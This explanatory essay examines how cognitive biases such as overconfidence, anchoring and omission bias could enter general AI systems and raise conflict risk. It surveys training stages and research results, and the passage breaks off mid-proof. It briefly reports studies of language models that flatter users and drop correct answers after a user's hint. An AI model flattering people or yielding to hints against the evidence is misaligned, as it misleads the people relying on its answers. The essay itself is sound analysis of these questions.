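# Human Cognitive Biases in Artificial General Intelligence and the Risk of Misjudgment and Conflict

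## What counts as a cognitive bias, in people and in machines

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm, such as the rules of probability or logic. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman brought the idea to wide attention in the 1970s with experiments in which people repeatedly misjudged probabilities in the same direction. Psychologists have since catalogued dozens of such errors. One of them, overconfidence, has long been suggested as a cause of lawsuits, strikes, failed businesses, stock market bubbles and wars.

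AI researchers now look for the same errors in machines. These errors matter most in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Such a system might bargain or compete with people and with other AI systems. If it overrated its own strength or misread its opponent, it could help cause a conflict that every party would have preferred to avoid.

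Most of the evidence on machines comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models in stages, and a bias could enter at any of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on instructions, example answers or people's ratings. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward, such as writing code that passes its tests.

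### The norm, and what falls outside it

Calling something a bias requires a norm to measure it against. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, defines bias strictly, as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer on tasks where that answer can be computed. This avoids disputes over what the model should have said. The drawback is that many judgments that matter in a conflict, such as how much punishment an opponent will take before giving in, have no known correct answer when the agent has to make them.

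Random error is different. A forecaster whose estimates scatter evenly around the truth is imprecise, while one whose estimates come out ten percent too high year after year is biased. Since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, one wrong answer shows very little, and researchers compare averages across matched prompts. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, describe such a test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The control prompt asks what share of a budget the model would allocate to some purpose. The treatment prompt first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to run from -1 to 1. (A respondent could reasonably take the 74% as a hint from somebody who knows the budget, so even this norm needs some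 defending.)

Ignorance and unusual preferences are not cognitive biases either. A model whose training text ends before an election will name the wrong president without any fault in its reasoning. An agent that would give up ten dollars to make its rival lose one is spiteful, and training might well produce conflict-prone preferences of that sort, but the agent may still hold accurate beliefs and act consistently on its preferences.

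*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, applies the term "cognitive bias" to machines for convenience. For anyone who objects that "cognitive" assumes a machine thinks, it suggests speaking of unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal performance on a task, which implies nothing about inner life. In practice, researchers mostly test machines for biases that psychologists have already catalogued in people. In *The Bias is in the Details*, for example, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 language models for eight well-known human biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. Such tests can find errors that people make, but they will tend to miss errors peculiar to machines, because nobody has listed them.

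### Overconfidence and calibration

The word "overconfidence" covers three different errors, which Moore and Healy named separately in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is rating one's own performance too high, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the students beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people many questions, such as the length of the Nile, and request a range with a 90% chance of containing each answer, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

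Overestimation and overplacement change in opposite directions as a task gets harder. Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question quizzes each. On easy quizzes the students scored 8.86 on average and thought they had scored 8.64, while on hard ones they scored 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50. So people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, but they think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones.

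Part of this pattern can arise without irrationality. Suppose a student expected a score of 5, scored 1, and has only a rough impression of how the quiz went. Under probability theory, she should combine her old expectation with the new impression. If she gives the expectation a quarter of the weight, her estimate is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, which is one point too high. She knows even less about the other students, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 5, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. Moore and Healy argue that imperfect information can produce both overestimation and underplacement, though they do not claim that people reason this exactly. Overestimation on hard tasks is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in reasoning, for machines as for students. Their account explains little about overprecision, which Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking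 systems*, later attributed to neglect of the many ways in which one could be wrong.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An agent that states a 90% chance of success before each of 100 tasks, and succeeds at 70, is miscalibrated by 20 percentage points at the 90% level. If the tasks are independent, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because with a true 90% chance on each task, the number of successes would average 90 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The agent's 70 successes are more than six standard deviations below that average.

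The agent expected 90 successes and got 70, so it overestimated itself. It was also too sure about each task, but overestimation and overprecision cannot be distinguished on a single task. Asking the agent about the total separates them. An agent whose best guess is 90 but which allows for anything from 65 to 100 overestimates itself without being badly overprecise, while one that rules out anything below 85 makes both errors.

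Measuring overplacement in this example requires adding a rival. Moore and Healy measure it as the believed difference between oneself and the other minus the real difference. If the agent, which expected 90 successes and achieved 70, expected its rival to succeed at 95 tasks and the rival managed 50, its overplacement is (90 − 95) − (70 − 50) = −25. The agent overestimates its own performance but underrates itself relative to its rival, which might make it too timid in a contest. Mutual optimism, in which rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%, depends much more on this comparison than on how highly each side rates itself in isolation.

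Calibration also doesn't measure whether the agent can tell which tasks it will fail, which anyone relying on it would want to know. If it had stated 70% confidence on every task, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not have distinguished the 30 tasks it failed from the rest.

Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that miscalibration is weaker evidence of irrationality than psychologists assume. Calibration tests compare an agent's confidence with how often it is right, but an agent is overconfident only if its confidence exceeds what its evidence supports. Someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook will be wrong more often than she expects, though her reasoning may be faultless. Miscalibration can also arise by chance. Suppose an urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and somebody draws one at random and tosses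 it ten times. Before the tossing starts, the rational confidence in heads is 60% for each toss, but either all ten tosses or none will land heads.

The urn example also applies to the 100 tasks. If they all ran through one piece of software, and an unannounced change to it broke 30 of them, the failures amount to a single surprise and the six standard deviations mean very little. Dorst still sees a use for calibration tests, but he wants researchers to work out first how far a rational agent would miss on the same test and then compare people with that. This should be easier for an AI system than for a person, at least in principle, because developers can record what information the system had.

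### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is one process that can produce overconfidence. In motivated reasoning, the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs the evidence. Kunda's classic review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes the motive to be accurate from the motive to reach a particular conclusion. For example, a student who wants to believe he will succeed at university recalls more of his successes than his failures and builds a theory about why his personality suits university. He believes he is objective because he does not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

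In Kunda's account, people come to believe what they want only so far as they can construct a justification that might persuade a neutral observer, and strong contrary evidence often stops them. The motive seems to act early, while people are taking in the evidence. In experiments, people showed less bias when they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments, but telling them afterward made no difference.

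Some neighbouring behaviours look similar:

- Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. It requires no wish. A patient can hunt for signs of the disease she dreads.
- Flattering a user, which AI researchers call sycophancy, means telling people what they would like to hear. The system's own working estimate may remain accurate.
- Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. A motivated reasoner is sincere.

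An agent's actions when it benefits from being accurate help to distinguish a mistaken belief from flattery or a lie. Suppose a system tells a client that a plan has a 90% chance of success. If it then budgets for failure, it flattered the client or lied, but if it budgets for success, it may have come to believe its own estimate.

Kunda's definition of motivation partly avoids the harder question of whether a machine can have a wish. It covers any preference about the outcome of a reasoning task and leaves open how the mind represents that preference. Read in terms of behaviour, it could include a system whose training rewarded one conclusion over another. But critics of the human research pointed out in the 1970s that people might draw flattering conclusions because their prior beliefs made those conclusions plausible, with no wish involved. This objection applies at least as strongly to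 machines. The natural test is to hold the evidence fixed, vary what the agent stands to gain from a conclusion, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Errors of belief and errors of choice

Suppose the agent with the 100 tasks earns $1 for each success and loses $5 for each failure. It believes it will succeed 90% of the time, so it values each task at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $5 = $0.40 and accepts all 100. It expects to earn $40 but loses $80, because its true success rate is 70%. Its choice was reasonable given its false belief. A different agent might know that its success rate is 70% and accept anyway because it has already paid for the equipment. It also loses $80, but better calibration wouldn't help because its error is in how it chooses.

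One experiment suggests that language models mostly make the first kind of error. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The experimenters picked tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, even though the conversation included its earlier failures. The decisions still followed the predictions closely, with models accepting contracts when their stated chance was above some threshold and declining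 when it was below. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational choices based on faulty estimates.

That conclusion is probably right in outline, though the test is more lenient than it sounds. They allowed each model its own threshold p at each level of accumulated profit w, and derived a utility function u, a measure of how much the model values each level of profit, from the point at which accepting and declining are equally good:

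p·u(w+1) + (1−p)·u(w−1) = u(w)

Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 yields a function that rises with profit, so finding such a function adds no evidence. The relevant evidence is that the models kept to a threshold quite consistently.

A second doubt is whether a model's stated confidence is the belief that guides its decisions. Over the nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its acceptance rate to roughly half, which was ideal, while its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. But a model would behave the same way if its decisions corrected for the inflation in its stated confidence. Part of the overconfidence would then be in what the model reports, not in what drives its choices. The models also had to answer without hidden reasoning, so the result may not apply to systems that reason first.

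### Hard cases

A negotiator who says she would win a strike, but privately gives herself even odds, is bluffing. She is not overconfident, because her beliefs violate no norm, though she would become biased if she began to plan as if her claim were true. Bluffing and overconfidence look the same to an observer, which is a problem for anyone who tests an AI system by asking how strong it is. Experimenters deal with this by paying people in a way that rewards honest answers. Moore and Healy paid their students 1 + 2p − S dollars for each prediction, where p is the probability the student gave to the score that occurred and S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities given. Certainty in the right score pays $2, certainty in a wrong one pays nothing, and on average people earn most by reporting what they believe. An AI system might need a similar incentive before its stated confidence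 is good evidence of what it believes.

An agent with an unusual but coherent prior is harder to classify. Suppose it begins 80% sure that smaller forces beat larger ones, and revises that opinion exactly as probability theory requires. It is unbiased by the standard of coherence and badly miscalibrated against the record of battles. Both verdicts are correct, which is why the definition includes a stated norm. Dorst notes that even philosophers who let an agent start from any prior accept that there is then a right level of confidence given its evidence, so the prior can excuse the starting point but not a failure to update. The distinction makes little difference to an opponent in the short run, since the agent will start the same ill-judged fight either way. It matters a good deal in the long run, because evidence will correct an odd prior unless the prior is close to certainty, whereas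 an agent that weighs evidence badly can stay wrong however much it sees.

A model may also reproduce a human error because it was asked to imitate someone. If a novelist asks for the thoughts of a gambler who believes that red is "due", a correct answer includes the gambler's mistake about probability, because the task is to portray the gambler. The same mistake is a bias when it appears in an answer that didn't call for it.

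Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested a case close to this boundary. They described a made-up experiment on coin-toss bets to two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, and then asked the models which bets they would take themselves. Some prompts said the participants were loss averse, meaning they gave losses more weight than equal gains, and others said they leaned towards gambling. Qwen weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, against 0.94 or slightly less after reading about the gamblers. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction but by less, from about 1.07 to between 1.22 and 1.26. The reported sample size, 10,583 people or 43, made almost no difference.

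In a further study, the models read abstracts of real scientific papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o's weighting of losses rose from 1.09 with no text to 1.79 after it read an abstract that reported the bias as strong. This result is more striking than that of the made-up experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, which is close to asking for imitation. The made-up experiment had no such instruction, and the models still copied the behaviour.

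### What it means to inherit a bias

*The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), a paper on language models' tendency to find order where there is none, describes the models' biases as a negative legacy of human data because people wrote the training text. Many writers on AI make similar claims in passing. But a bias can be "inherited" in at least three senses, each of which requires different evidence.

Saying that a model has a human bias can mean that it copied the error from people. In that case, human mistakes in the training text or in raters' judgments caused the model's mistakes, and removing the human mistakes from the data should weaken the bias. A model can also copy inaccurately and learn a bias that the people did not show. Yechiam and Tarabeih told models about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice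 shows only a preference for more money, but the models came to favour Tenits.

It can also mean that the error arose independently because the machine faces pressures like those on people, such as too little time, too little information, and rewards for sounding sure. Moore's explanation of overprecision may be an example. It holds that a reasoner that cannot check every way it could be wrong will tend to be too certain, so this kind of bias could appear even in a system with no human ancestors and no exposure to human text.

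The likeness may also be superficial. Huang and colleagues found that three language models picked the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, where chance would give about 37%. People answering surveys are also sensitive to the order of options. But Huang and colleagues class the models' bias as a product of how developers train them, and its cause may have little in common with the human one.

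Test scores alone will rarely show which claim is true, and tracing a bias to a stage of training doesn't settle it either. Itzhak and colleagues found that pretraining shaped their models' biases more than fine-tuning did. This is consistent with models copying human biases, since most of the human text comes in during pretraining, but it is equally consistent with a bias that develops from the task of predicting text, whoever wrote it. The causes can also combine. A model might pick up a habit of overstatement from human writing and keep it because raters reward confident answers.

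The difference matters for the study of conflict. Much of what scholars know about overconfidence and war, including when the error grows and what reduces it, comes from studying human leaders. Some of that knowledge should apply to a machine whose overconfidence has the same causes, but a machine that only resembles people in its quiz results could behave quite differently against an opponent.

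## How human biases could pass into a general AI

Human errors could reach a general AI through the text it learns to predict, the ratings that shape its answers, the behaviour from which it infers people's values, or a direct copy of the brain. Developers of current language models rely heavily on text and ratings. Text contains judgments that people chose to write down, while a copied brain would include the mechanisms that produced them.

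### Predicting human text

In pretraining, a language model scores better when it gives a higher probability to the words a person actually wrote next. Whether those words are true matters only so far as it helps predict them. Suppose that 70% of writers expect a coming war to be short, although only half of such wars are short. When predicting what the next writer will claim, the model scores best by giving a short war 70%, and it would score worse with the historically correct 50%. Pretraining therefore teaches the model what people tend to say, including their mistakes.

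Training on human text also passes on corrections to human biases, because the text includes histories of failed offensives and textbooks on overconfidence. A good model can continue a boastful speech or a sober history, and later training strongly affects which kind of answer it gives to a plain question. However, text leaves out most of the mental process that produced it. In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, a wish affects which memories come to mind, but a reader of the resulting essay sees only a one-sided list of reasons. A model could learn to write such lists without having anything like the wish.

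Prediction can also exaggerate a bias. If 60% of people lean towards one option, a model that learns this exactly but always gives its most probable answer will choose that option every time. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, a study of judging character from faces, found a larger bias in GPT-4o's judgments of competence than in people's. GPT-4o's bias was also larger on a nine-point scale, so picking the likelier of two answers cannot fully explain the difference.

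### Swapping the instruction data

Early evidence pointed to fine-tuning as the source of the biases. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with versions tuned on instructions or human feedback. One test measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Given a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the $4,000 option, which is worth $800 on average against $750. If the chances rise to 80% and 100%, many switch to the certain $3,000, although the $4,000 option is now worth $3,200 on average. The bias score is the increase in the share of answers choosing the $3,000 option from the first choice to the second. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00, and text-davinci-003, a tuned descendant, scored 0.67. Instruction tuning raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29.

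These results show that the bias appears after tuning, but the tuning data may not have contained it. The pretrained models often replied to a question with more questions, so the experimenters had to compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead. A model that barely understands the task may score near zero because its answers are close to random.

In their 2025 experiment, Itzhak and colleagues separated the effects of the pretrained model from those of the instruction data by swapping the data between two models, a method they call cross-tuning. Developers had tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each pretrained model on both datasets and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the examples, producing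 twelve models. If biases came from the instruction data, the models tuned on Tulu-2 should show similar biases whichever pretrained model they started from.

The experimenters then tested each model for 32 biases and used its 32 scores as coordinates, so that similar models lay close together. They used the silhouette score to compare the two ways of grouping the models. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all models. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

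| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

A clustering algorithm working without labels also reached a silhouette score of 0.104, and its groups almost matched the pretrained models. So the pretrained model matters more than the instruction data. But 0.104 is a low score, since models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining. The figure for shared instruction data was about 4%. When the experimenters used about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, with a silhouette score of 0.034 against 0.066 for pretraining. Chance also affected the results, since some biases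 were near zero with one random seed and much higher with another.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and any of these differences could have produced the result. Itzhak and colleagues reduced this concern by replicating the result with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are much more alike in design. They tested versions that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, and these also grouped mainly by pretrained model. However, all four pretrained models are small and old by current standards, and fine-tuning in the main experiment adjusted only a limited set of added weights. The main experiment also swapped only instruction data, so it cannot show what reinforcement learning adds.

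### What later training adds

Some biases depend on the exact wording of a question, which may explain part of the disagreement about where they come from. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked Olmo-3-7B, a newer open model, for thousands of arbitrary choices at four stages of its training. They then put the same questions in everyday settings. For example, a model that always names the monarch when asked for a random butterfly might also recommend the monarch for a birthday invitation. Preferences that persisted after this rewording appeared in 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training. Those that disappeared with rewording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Always naming the monarch is not a serious error of judgment, but if cognitive biases follow the same pattern, researchers who test with one fixed wording will tend to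 trace them to later training, while those who average over many scenarios will tend to trace them to pretraining.

The format of the question can mislead researchers too. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is C". Four of five pretrained models did this less than 4% as often as their chat versions, and the paper concluded that later training largely shapes the weakness. A few months later, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reached a different view, because most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in a chat format and so have few correct answers to abandon. When the questions were in plain text, pretrained models often abandoned correct answers, and the apparent increase from chat training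 disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it.

The later paper traces most of these switches to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads reversed 69 to 92% of the switches, and the heads were already present before any chat training. Training a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. The mechanism therefore seems to come from pretraining, probably because a just-stated answer helps predict what comes next in human text. The finding covers multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role when models wrote freely.

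Biases in moral judgment are harder to reconcile with the view that pretraining is the main source. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave several language models and 285 Americans 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. People often show omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action, and the models showed it more strongly. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice flipped when the experimenters reworded the question. People showed no such tendency, so the models are unlikely to have copied it from them. Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

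To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the chat version showed both biases, while the pretrained version did not. Centaur, a version that its developers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither, so training on records of human choices did not produce the human error. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbots. This is plausible, but they compared versions of only one model, and the pretrained version may have looked unbiased partly because it handled the questions poorly.

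Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also casts doubt on any simple link between the "no" answers and human caution. He separately varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels in 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. On a scale from -1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning leaned towards "no" by 0.91. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. The model had no clear tendency to reject the proposal itself. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed nearly unbiased on the usual test, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 once Huang balanced the words, labels and positions.

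Later training does not always add bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* describes a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors found in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

### Learning from human ratings

Training on ratings passes on people's reactions to answers, which can differ from the answers they would give themselves. A rater who dislikes being contradicted may mark down a correct reply, even if she would never flatter anyone herself. Raters can also miss errors. Maier told Dolan that asking people how good a response seems is not enough to detect biases like those in the moral dilemmas. A rater who sees a single sensible answer cannot tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently.

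Training on ratings can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. Developers commonly fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer. A standard formula for answers A and B with rewards r is:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose raters choose advice to do nothing over equally good advice to act 60% of the time. The formula then gives inaction a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase its reward, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of recommending inaction by e^(0.41/β). If the model starts at even odds and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, about 58 to 1, and the model recommends inaction 98% of the time. If β is 1, it recommends inaction 60% of the time, the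 same rate as the raters. This could explain an amplified omission bias, but the comparison of Llama versions did not test it.

Errors from text can also enter through the reward model, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama initially favoured words about agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as closeness to others. Closing this gap seemed to take roughly 100,000 or more human comparisons, and in an exploratory test with Qwen, another model family, 100,000 were not enough. Even careful raters may therefore fail to remove a bias that the reward model inherited from pretraining.

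### Inferring values from behaviour

An AI might instead work out what people want by watching what they do. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. This is difficult because people do not always act in their own interests. If a chess player loses her queen, the loss alone does not show whether she wanted to win and played badly or wanted to lose and played well.

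Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep this problem goes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains her preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her complete behaviour, π, is the result of applying one to the other:

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows a person's policy π perfectly cannot recover her reward function R, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. Acting on a mistaken guess could also lead to a large loss. Whatever policy an AI chooses on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

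Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Another is that she has no preferences and merely follows a fixed rule. A third is that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always plans against her own wishes. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and her behavior is identical. The third explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

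The sensible explanation is long because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, and measures of simplicity also depend on the programming language. Even without this conjecture, separating preference from bias requires assumptions about what people value or what counts as reasonable. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and they cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

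Developers already make such assumptions. The reward model formula in the previous section treats raters as noisily rational: they usually choose what they value more and otherwise err at random. If every rater makes the same mistake, the formula counts it as a preference. A language model might do better by learning from the many texts where people explain one another's mistakes. Its developers would still have to decide whose explanations to trust, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

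An AI could mistake a human bias for spite, which could make it more willing to fight. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives the example of the fixed-pie error, the false belief that every gain for the other side is a loss for one's own.

Suppose an employer wants to move a factory's annual shutdown from July to August, which would save the firm $40,000. The workers don't mind either month. Their union's negotiator assumes that the firm's saving must come out of her members' pockets, so she refuses. A public fund then offers the workers compensation, and she agrees only when it reaches $40,000. An AI that has studied both sides' accounts knows that the change costs the workers nothing. If it also assumes that she knows this, it might explain her conduct with a value function:

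value = own side's gain − k × other side's gain

She was about to agree at $40,000, so 40,000 − k × 40,000 = 0, and k = 1. The AI concludes that she would give up a dollar to cost the employer a dollar.

If the AI adopts these values and bargains for the union, it will behave much worse than the negotiator did. Suppose a strike would cost the workers $100,000 and the firm $150,000. The negotiator wants to avoid the strike because she can see the lost wages. The AI counts the firm's loss as a gain, so it values the strike at −100,000 + 150,000 = $50,000 and prefers it to leaving things as they are. The negotiator's error was also easier to correct. She would drop her objection to July work once she learned that her members didn't mind it, but the AI already knows this and objects anyway. Testing the AI's beliefs would not reveal the problem, because what was a mistaken belief in the human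 has become a preference in the AI.

One remedy is to give the negotiator accurate figures and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, the observer can attribute her refusal to a mistake. This assumes that new facts change people's beliefs but not their values, which is reasonable in this case but is still a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Most records of past negotiations also include no such test. Assuming that every refusal is a mistake would be no safer, since some people are spiteful.

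### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run a simulation of it on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human being. If it worked, it would copy the person's memories, values and ways of reasoning together, so it would reproduce biases more faithfully than any other route. For example, if a general overrated his army, his emulation would overrate it for the same reasons.

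A copy of a human brain would inherit its biases by default because engineers could copy the brain's structure without understanding how it reasons. They would judge success by whether the copy behaved like the original. If the original's estimates shifted towards irrelevant numbers and the copy's did not, the engineers would suspect a fault in the scan. They would also be copying a few individuals, so those people's particular errors would matter more than the average errors that psychologists measure in large groups.

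Some errors could change without anyone editing the simulated brain. Fatigue, hunger and physical fear depend on signals from the body, and engineers would have to simulate those signals and could alter them. A copy that ran ten times faster would have ten times as long to think before a deadline, so mistakes caused by haste might become rarer. Mistakes that come from how the person searches memory or weighs evidence would remain, and the copy might only use the extra time to build better justifications for what it already wanted to believe.

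Running many copies would not remove a shared bias either. Suppose each copy of the general overestimates the chance of victory by 10 percentage points on average, with independent random errors of about 15 points. Averaging the estimates of 100 copies reduces the random error to 15/√100 = 1.5 points, but the average is still 10 points too high. The copies' agreement might even make the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

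To remove the bias, the engineers would have to change the mechanism that causes it, which might also have useful functions. Examining the simulated brain would give them more evidence than observing behaviour alone, but they would still have to decide what counts as an error. For example, if they found a circuit that makes someone refuse a favourable bet, they could not tell from its wiring whether the person misjudges the risk or really dislikes losing.

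A brain-like AI would borrow some principles from the brain, such as how it learns from reward, without copying any one person. It could inherit biases that come from those principles, but not those that come from a human childhood or body, unless its designers or training data reintroduced them. To leave a bias out, designers would need to know which principle causes it. Evidence from current language models suggests that they could easily guess wrong, because some biases that look like products of the brain also appear in these models, whose machinery is very different. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports that models that learn from past outcomes favour options that did well relative to their alternatives, even when another option gives a higher absolute reward. People make the same mistake, and the study found preliminary signs of it in models without any fine-tuning.

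## Why an AI could develop similar biases without copying people

An AI that had never seen human text might still make the same errors as people if it faced the problems that cause them. Researchers have traced human biases to limited computing power, uncertain estimates, differences in how harmful mistakes are, and pressure to compete with or persuade others. These explanations rest on premises that may not hold for a machine. Several of them also explain biased behaviour better than biased belief, and a machine might learn the behaviour without the false belief.

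### Limited computation

Thinking takes time and energy, so an accurate answer can cost more than it is worth. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to explain human thought as the best use of limited mental resources. Of all the methods a person's brain could use to make a judgment, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

Here u(result) is how good the resulting judgment or decision is for her, and the cost is what she could otherwise have done with the time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have mostly solved this problem already by giving her simple rules that work well enough, so she doesn't have to solve it each time she thinks.

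Anchoring can result from this trade-off. Suppose someone begins with an irrelevant number 100 units below the right answer, and each second of thought removes a fifth of the remaining gap. Each unit of error costs her one cent and each second costs two cents. Another second pays for itself only while the gap is larger than 10 units, so she stops after eleven seconds, about 8.6 units too low. If she had started 100 units too high, she would have stopped 8.6 units too high. Her error always lies on the side of the anchor, although she used her time as well as she could. (Someone who knew the size of the gap would jump straight to the answer. In more realistic versions she doesn't know it, and she stops after the number of steps that usually pays best.)

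The premise holds for machines. Lieder and Griffiths took the idea from AI research, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would perform better on the same hardware. A faster computer can adjust for longer, but it still has to stop at some point, and in a contest a rival may act while it is computing.

It is less clear whether a machine would develop the same biases as people, because different operations are difficult for it. Long multiplication, for example, is hard for people but easy for computers. Both, however, would struggle to examine every way a war could go. Lieder and Griffiths note that people often consider only the best and worst outcomes, which can make them too afraid of flying or too fond of lotteries. They add that this may be a sensible use of limited attention. An AI that could examine only a few possible outcomes of a conflict would need some rule for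 choosing them, and a rule that favoured extreme outcomes would distort its decisions in a similar way.

A weakness of the approach is that a researcher can explain almost any error by assuming the right costs. When a resource-rational model predicts people's behaviour badly, the recommended procedure is to revise the assumed costs or mechanisms and try again. Lieder and Griffiths present it as a method and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also report that people gather more evidence than is optimal in simple perceptual tasks, which is the opposite of stopping early. Machines should be easier to study, since an experimenter can give a system ten times as much computation and see whether the bias shrinks. If it doesn't, limited computation probably isn't the cause.

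### Choosing among noisy estimates

An agent whose estimates are all unbiased will still tend to overrate the plan it chooses. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are all worth exactly 0, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 1.54. The average is 0.56 with two plans and 1.03 with four, so the more plans the agent compares, the more it overrates its choice on average.

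Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on the plans being equal. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value, and let c be the plan the agent chooses and b the plan that is really best. Then

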